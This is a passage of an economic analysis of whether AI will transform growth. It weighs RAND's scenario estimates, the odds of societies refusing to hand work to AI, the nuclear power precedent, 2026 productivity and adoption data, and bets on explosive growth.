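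The estimate for Agent World is probably too high because the model treats AI and people as perfect substitutes, so there are no weak links, and leaves out political backlash and the cost of moving displaced workers. RAND acknowledges that growth would probably be much lower if AI and people complemented each other. The average gap of 3.8 percentage points a year therefore separates two extremes, and real refusals would fall somewhere between them.

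In RAND's model runs, the economy grows only slightly faster than in Tool World when AI agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, but at least 25 points faster by 2045 when they make up 90% or more. This gap doesn't show that even partial refusal would greatly slow growth, because AI's share differs between runs only because computing is scarcer or agents are less efficient in some of them. No rule keeps the share down, so we can't infer from these runs what would happen if a country with plentiful AI reserved a tenth of its research for people.

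RAND also estimates that the safety and other benefits of Tool World would have to equal between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP to make up for the output lost through 2045, depending on how much society dislikes risk. RAND calls this a fairly low bar if the alternative carries a risk of catastrophe. So a country could reasonably refuse for decades. The harder problem is that the benefits of refusing are uncertain and shared with the whole world, while the country itself loses wages and tax revenue.

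### Whether refusal survives competition

A country that refuses to hand work over to AI falls further behind each year that others don't refuse. RAND's model has only one economy, but its growth rates give an idea of how quickly the gap would widen. The table assumes that the refusing country starts level with the others and grows by 2% a year.

| Growth in countries that use AI freely | Refusing country's relative income after 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
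|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 91% | 82% | 68% |
| 4.6% (RAND's median) | 78% | 60% | 37% |
| 5.8% (RAND's average) | 69% | 48% | 23% |

Voters can tolerate the first row for a long time. Italy's output per person hardly grew between 2000 and 2019, while that of the United States rose by about a quarter, and Italians still did not copy American rules. The other two rows are much harder to tolerate, especially for a country that worries about its neighbours' armies. This creates a difficulty for the untransformative scenario. If AI would add little to growth, a country loses little by refusing it and can keep refusing, but the refusal isn't what keeps growth low. If AI would add a lot, refusal would hold growth down, but the country would be under intense pressure to give it up.

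Some work is much better protected from foreign competition than other work. A firm that isn't allowed to use AI to design software loses its customers to foreign firms that are, but a hospital in Ohio doesn't lose patients with broken hips to a hospital in Singapore. New domestic firms can undercut old ones, but they need the same licences. Refusal to hand work over to AI should therefore last longest in health care, schools, construction, courts and government, which are large and probably essential.

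AI therapy suggests that even this protection can have gaps. Psychotherapy is licensed, personal work, and American states already disagree about AI's role in it. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* reports that Nevada bans companies from offering AI mental health chatbots, while Utah allows them if they disclose that they are AI. A new Colorado law requires a licensed human to deliver psychotherapy, according to its sponsors' press release in EIN Presswire, *Legislation to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Signed Into Law*. Governor Newsom vetoed a California ban on AI therapy as too broad, but invited a narrower bill. The federal government has promised to oppose "cumbersome regulation" of AI.

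About half of American adults use chatbots, and nothing prevents someone in Nevada from talking to a general-purpose one about a divorce. A therapist's licence remains valuable only as long as people still want to see a licensed therapist.

#### Who lobbies for what

AI companies have money and a strong interest in removing restrictions. KALW reports that hospital groups, health plans and technology companies all opposed AB 1979. The bill passed, but only after its author narrowed it. According to World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, which relays reporting by the Mercury News, the doctors' association and the hospital association both ended up neutral, though the doctors' association had opposed earlier versions that would have banned AI tools more broadly. It is unclear whether the final law bans any AI that hospitals now use, and neither the author's office nor the nurses' union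 gave an example when asked.

That could mean the law has no practical effect, but it may also be why it passed. Forbidding something nobody has yet is much easier than taking it away later. Partnership on AI's *planning for more than one future* reports a similar pattern from the non-profit's global discussions of policies for several possible futures. The strongest pushback was against pausing AI agents already in use, and participants preferred to deal with risks before deployment. If this is typical, the laws that last will be those passed before AI is good enough to do the work, which makes the next few years more important than the following twenty.

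Public support for protecting jobs could also weaken as AI spreads. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have studied when governments should steer technology towards inventions that raise the incomes of the lowest earners. They find that steering becomes "less powerful and less desirable" as labour's role in the economy declines. Once wages are a small part of income, governments can help people more by sharing out the profits from machines. But as long as refusal works, wages remain most of national income and most voters have a job to defend, so refusal tends to sustain itself. If it starts to fail, support for it tends to fall, which weakens it further.

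#### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best precedent for a long refusal. Austria finished building a reactor at Zwentendorf in the 1970s, and in 1978 its voters chose not to switch it on. California has barred new nuclear plants since 1976, until there is a permanent way to dispose of the waste. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023, although neighbouring France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear plants. These refusals lasted for decades in rich, open economies whose neighbours used the technology safely. High construction costs also kept plants from being built in many places, but they cannot explain why Austria and Germany gave up plants that were ready to run.

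Countries could afford to refuse nuclear power. Coal and gas, and later wind and solar, could supply the same electricity. If a country spends 2% of its income on electricity, and nuclear power would have halved the price, refusing it costs 1% of income. In RAND's median case, refusing to let AI act as an agent costs more than 1% of income in the first year, and the loss keeps growing.

Refusal of nuclear power has also begun to weaken as electricity has become more valuable. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. In the United States, Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy 20 years of power for its data centres from a reactor at Three Mile Island, the site of the country's worst nuclear accident. The deal was meant to let the reactor's owner afford to restart it.

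## What the economy shows so far, and what would tell the views apart

In autumn 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release, US productivity was growing at about its long-run rate. This is what you would expect both if AI will never transform the economy and if the transformation will take decades. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, give the fullest official account in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. In analysis done mostly in June, they found that data-centre investment and AI adoption had risen fast, but the effects on jobs and productivity still looked small. They think large productivity gains are likely to follow.

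### Productivity

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Mutikani, *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, 2026). That is a rise of about 0.9% over the three months. Quarterly figures vary a lot, and statisticians revise them. They have raised their estimate of second-quarter growth from 1.4% to 2.1%. Over the year to the third quarter, productivity also rose by 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, 2026).

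US labour productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT, and Carollo and colleagues think it mostly reflects factors already at work before generative AI spread.

Some of the growth also has little to do with people working better. An analysis in Mint (2026) cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which found that underlying productivity gains were close to zero after excluding the effect of the investment boom. Stricter immigration policy had also reduced the number of workers in farming and construction, and when workers who produce less than average leave, the average rises even though nobody produces more.

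Other economists see an early effect. Imas originally wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that AI's gains were not yet visible in the national figures. He changed his mind in March 2026, after statisticians revised the figures sharply upwards. The Harvard economist Jason Furman also thinks he sees a small effect, but calls the signs debatable. The two sides probably differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point, too little to show up clearly in data this noisy.

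If AI caused the pickup in productivity growth, the pickup should be concentrated in the sectors that can use AI most. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, compared highly exposed sectors, such as finance and information, with less exposed ones, such as construction and hospitality. Productivity seems to grow faster in the exposed sectors, but the trends in both groups have stayed fairly steady, so productivity in the exposed sectors may have been growing faster all along.

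The same productivity release shows that workers' share of output in these businesses fell to 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947, which fits less well with an unchanged economy. (The 60% in Korinek and colleagues' model is a different measure.) The share had been falling for much of this century, so AI can't be the main cause of the low level, but a faster fall from here would be a warning sign.

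### The data-centre boom

The clearest effect of AI on the economy so far comes from building it. Companies announced more than $1 trillion of new data-centre projects in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ's summary of Carollo and colleagues' paper. In the paper's middle scenario, data-centre investment reaches an annual rate of more than $880 billion by the end of 2027, or over 2% of GDP.

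About half of this money goes to imports, mainly high-tech equipment, and imports don't add to US output. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate the net effect. He found that the building boom alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when he included extra spending by people whose shares had gone up. He had earlier estimated that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, but Mint points out that such calculations don't deduct imported equipment.

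This spending reflects what investors expect from AI, but it is weak evidence of whether they are right. It would raise GDP for a while even if the finished data centres turned out to be useless. A crash would be equally hard to interpret, since internet use grew far beyond its boom-time level after share prices collapsed in 2000.

### How much people use AI

Survey results vary widely depending on what is counted. In the table, the 2025 figure for US firms comes from Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, the figures for working hours come from Mint's analysis, and the rest come from JRJ's summary.

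| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| US firms using AI, Census Bureau survey, end of 2025 | 18% |
| US firms using AI, latest Census Bureau figure in Carollo and colleagues' paper | About 20% |
| Firms using AI, other surveys | 58–78% |
| US workers who use AI at work, early 2026 | More than 40% |
| US workers who use AI at work every day | About 10% |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI, late 2024 | 4.1% |
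| Working hours in which people use generative AI, mid-2025 | 5.7% |

The Census Bureau's figure is low partly because most firms are small, and small firms use AI less. Differences in how surveys word their questions and weight the answers also affect the results. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 69% of businesses reported using AI. But according to Mint, executives in a study led by the Bank of England's Ivan Yotzov used AI for only about an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable gain in productivity.

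The share of working hours spent using AI is the most useful of these measures for estimating AI's effect on output. It rose by 1.6 percentage points between late 2024 and mid-2025. If AI makes people 15–30% more productive while they use it, as studies of real workplaces suggest, this increase raises productivity by 0.24–0.48%. Mint calls a similar estimate almost certainly too generous, because it assumes that workers use all the time they save productively.

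By the same arithmetic, the share of working hours spent using AI would have to rise by 5 to 10 points every year to add 1.5 points a year, which would match the industrial revolution. It was rising by 2 or 3. AI agents have improved a lot since mid-2025, though, so both the share and the gain per hour may be higher now.

The consultancy McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of firms reported any effect on operating profit, little changed from a year earlier. That is disappointing for the firms, but it is weak evidence about productivity. If every insurer cuts its costs by 10% and competition forces them all to pass the savings on to customers, no insurer reports higher profits. The survey also asked only whether there was any effect, so a firm whose gain from AI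 grew tenfold would count the same in both years.

Executives in another survey do report gains, which seemed to come mostly from innovation and higher demand rather than lower costs (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, *AI, Productivity, and Work*, 2026). But the measured gains were smaller than the ones the executives perceived. Developers have also overestimated their own speed, so it makes sense to trust the measurements more.

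### AI companies' revenue

The best evidence against a permanent fizzle is how much customers are paying. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). This is far below the trillions that Patel expects companies to spend once AI can replace knowledge workers, but the gap has narrowed very quickly. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic alone takes in about $68 billion a year. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions, which is several hundred times as much, whereas Patel estimated a ten-thousandfold gap for the whole industry.

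Much of Anthropic's revenue growth comes from existing customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year ago now spend roughly nine times as much. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 in the past year, up from about 950. So many businesses probably wouldn't increase their spending this much on something that didn't help them. Surveys that only ask whether a firm uses AI can't detect this increase, because a firm that goes from a few chatbot accounts to thousands of agents already counted as a user.

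Anthropic's revenue growth has begun to slow. Revenue rose by about 144% from the first quarter to the second and by 47% from the second to the third, though 47% growth every quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also reports that the company returned to an operating loss.

Even so, $68 billion in revenue is only about 0.2% of US GDP, and some of that revenue comes from other countries. Customers presumably gain more than they pay, so revenue probably understates the value of AI. But some firms may be buying AI because they fear being left behind, and they could cut back if the gains don't appear.

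### Young workers

AI seems to have made it harder for some people to find their first jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to older workers in the same occupations and to people in less exposed ones. In their August 2026 update, they put the gap at 19% but reported no widespread displacement.

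Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. AI could affect junior staff most because they do more of the simple, standardised work it handles well, while experienced staff know things about their firm that nobody has written down. But the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies had hired far too many people during the pandemic. Firms under pressure often stop hiring before they lay anyone off, which hurts new graduates most. The Stanford economists compared workers within the same firms. This controls for shocks that affect a firm's whole workforce equally, but not for shocks that lead a firm to cut junior hiring first.

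The gap has grown even though the central bank's main rate has fallen from a peak of more than 5.25% to between 3.75% and 4%. If interest rates were the main cause, the gap should have begun to close by now. This makes AI a more likely explanation, though hiring can take years to recover. Firms may also be hiring fewer graduates because they expect AI to do the work soon, in which case the jobs would disappear before AI could do them.

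Whatever the cause, the effect on the whole economy is small. If young people in the most exposed occupations hold 2% of all jobs, a 16% fall in their employment means about 0.3% fewer jobs, and some of those people will find other work. The gap is evidence that AI can replace some paid thinking work, but we can't infer from it whether replacing much more of that work would speed up growth.

### Why small effects fit several views

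AI may have had little effect so far because it lacks important abilities. As late as July 2026, the best system failed 84% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Most available statistics describe an economy using even weaker models, so we can't infer from them what would happen with AI that could do most thinking work.

Slow adoption would produce the same figures. Most firms use AI in only a few departments, such as IT and marketing, and have not redesigned their work around it. The productivity J-curve could also temporarily hide some of the benefit. Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, takes roughly this view and expects AI to raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually", according to Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI's Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*.

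The evidence so far is also consistent with the weak-links and refusal explanations. AI has helped developers write much more code without a similar increase in finished software, and licensing rules keep many decisions in medicine and law with people.

If people used generative AI in about 6% of their working hours, output could have risen by only about 6% even if AI had done all of that work instantly. So the total effect was small mainly because people rarely used AI, and outside software, AI did too little work for weak links to hold back. Refusal doesn't explain much of the small effect so far either. Many of the laws that reserve work for people haven't taken effect, and most people use AI only lightly even in office jobs that no law protects.

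That leaves missing ability and slow adoption, which are hard to tell apart. A manager who tries an unreliable agent and gives up looks the same in a survey as one who never found time to try it. Weak links and refusal could still become the main obstacles later, once AI can do more of the work and firms want to use it. We can therefore learn very little from the present record about the strict form of untransformative AI, which depends on those two obstacles lasting.

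### Observations that would separate the views

The table shows what each explanation predicts for the next several years. The explanations can be true at the same time, so the results may well be mixed.

| Observation | AI lacks key abilities | Adoption is slow | Weak links limit the total | People refuse to hand over work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and wages in work left to people | Rise about as fast as before | Rise faster only after use deepens | Rise faster, while AI-made services get cheaper | Rise fastest where the law requires a person |
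| Firms built around AI | Need about as many staff as their rivals | Take customers from older firms | Grow until they need more human work, then hire | Grow quickly only in unregulated trades |
| Countries with looser rules | No clear advantage | A small lead, mostly from new firms | No clear advantage, unless their rules free the scarce work | Pull ahead in the sectors others protect |
| Use of AI after a legal barrier falls | Hardly changes | Rises over many years | Rises quickly, but total output hardly does | Rises quickly, and output follows |
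| Productivity after a firm reorganises | Little gain | Large gain | Gain stops at the next step that needs a person | Large gain, except where a person must approve the work |

#### Prices and wages

Prices don't yet show the pattern that weak links predict. They have risen most steeply for things that data centres need, such as memory chips. The price of a category of consumer goods that includes computers and audio equipment rose almost 8% in the year to March 2026, after falling about 3% a year for three years. Software prices have also risen, possibly because companies are charging for new AI features. If AI were making thinking work abundant, software should be one of the first things to get cheaper.

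This test is easy to misread because prices and wages also rise for other reasons. Health care and education have been getting more expensive relative to other things for decades, so only a faster rise would count as evidence. Electricians' wages might go up because they are wiring data centres, and carers' wages because fewer immigrants are arriving. The fairest test would compare similar jobs that differ in how much of the work AI can do, or the same job in places that give it different legal protection.

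#### Firms built around AI

Anthropic is one firm built around AI, and it says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Its revenue over the past 12 months grew by about 1,200% and its workforce by about 170%, which brought revenue per employee to more than $6.6 million. But the figures in its filing imply that computing and infrastructure cost about $19 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 56% of revenue. Revenue per employee therefore overstates how much each employee can produce, because much of the revenue pays for chips and electricity.

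A small accounting or insurance firm that used AI to serve as many clients as a rival with ten times the staff would be much better evidence, because it would be selling an ordinary service in a competitive market. If such firms became common, AI's lack of ability would no longer be a good explanation for low growth. If they stayed rare in lightly regulated trades even after AI passed realistic tests of the work, the likely reason would be some weak link in the business.

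#### Looser rules and fallen barriers

Comparisons between countries will take a long time to show whether looser rules raise growth. If a country with looser rules grew one percentage point faster each year than another country, it would gain only about 5% on that country in five years, and gaps of that size often arise for other reasons. Comparisons between US states, or of the same industry in different places, should show an effect sooner.

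But even these can mislead. *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, by researchers at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares how much industries in each state used AI in 2025 and 2026 with how they performed from 2016 to 2024. A link between the two would mostly reflect what kinds of industries adopt AI, because most of that performance came before they adopted it.

Changes in the law offer cleaner tests. In August 2023, California allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Waymo's paid rides across all its cities rose from roughly 10,000 a week that year to more than 250,000 by spring 2025. Customers wanted the service, and regulation had been part of what held it back. The increase took nearly two years because Waymo still had to build and test its fleet.

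New restrictions can be just as informative. California's AB 1979 may change nothing when it takes effect in January 2027. But if hospitals in other states later let AI do licensed clinical work and treat many more patients per nurse or doctor, the difference will show how much California loses by not allowing the same.

#### Reorganisation

The gains from reorganisation may appear first outside the technology industry. Mint notes that much of the US productivity revival of the 1990s came from retailers, which used computers to manage deliveries and stock. A similar improvement at wholesalers or insurers would be better evidence for the slow view than another good year for software companies. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap in productivity growth between sectors with high and low exposure to AI, and for signs that AI investment is raising productivity.

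Firms that reorganise early are probably better managed, so simply comparing them with others would exaggerate AI's effect. The best comparison would be between branches of one company that adopt the same new process at different times. If most branches gained a lot, the case for the slow view would be much stronger. If each branch gained a little and then got stuck waiting for human approval or physical work, the case for lasting weak links would be stronger.

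### Moll's bet

The economist Benjamin Moll has bet money that growth will not become explosive. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win unless inflation-adjusted US output per person rises by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill are betting that it will.

| | Stake if growth stays below 15% | Stake if growth reaches 15% |
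|---|---|---|
| MacAskill against Moll | MacAskill pays $10,000 | Moll pays $40,000 |
| Albanie against Ho | Albanie pays $25,000 | Ho pays $100,000 |
| Cohen against Ho | Cohen pays $25,000 | Ho pays $100,000 |

They measure growth from the highest level output per person had reached at least a year earlier, so that a recovery from a deep recession doesn't count. They will count only humans as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

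At these odds, each side breaks even if the chance of 15% growth is 20%, so the bettors may disagree less than it seems. MacAskill could put the chance at 25%, and so think he will probably lose, while Moll could put it at 15%. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) calls the disagreement genuine and sides with Moll.

A win for MacAskill would almost certainly mean that the economy had been transformed. The main exception is a major war, since US output per person grew by more than 15% a year during the mobilisation of the early 1940s. But Moll could also win if the economy were transformed, so his winning would rule out very little. If output per person grew by 10% a year from now on, Americans would be twice as rich by the end of 2033, and Moll would still win. He would win even at 14% a year, which would make them about 2.6 times as rich. Moll and Imas quote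 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI could push growth to 10–15%, and MacAskill could lose even if that happened.

The bet also ends too early to test some forecasts of rapid change. In Scott Alexander's most likely scenario, GDP takes off in the late 2030s, after Moll has already won. An older bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders allows more time. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if either world output or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% in any year before 2043. The energy condition is useful because it doesn't depend on GDP being measured correctly. But 30% is an even higher threshold than the one in Moll's bet, so Sanders could also win in a transformed world.

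A bet about untransformative AI would need a much lower threshold and a longer period. If output per person grew by 3.5% a year, it would be 28% higher at the end of 2033 than in autumn 2026, compared with 15% higher at the usual rate of 2%. Even a 28% rise would be only weak evidence of AI's effect, because the United States grew about that fast for much of the 1960s. Twenty years at that rate would double output per person, which would be much harder to explain without AI. If growth stayed at 2%, the bettors would still need to examine prices, new firms and changes in the law to find out why.
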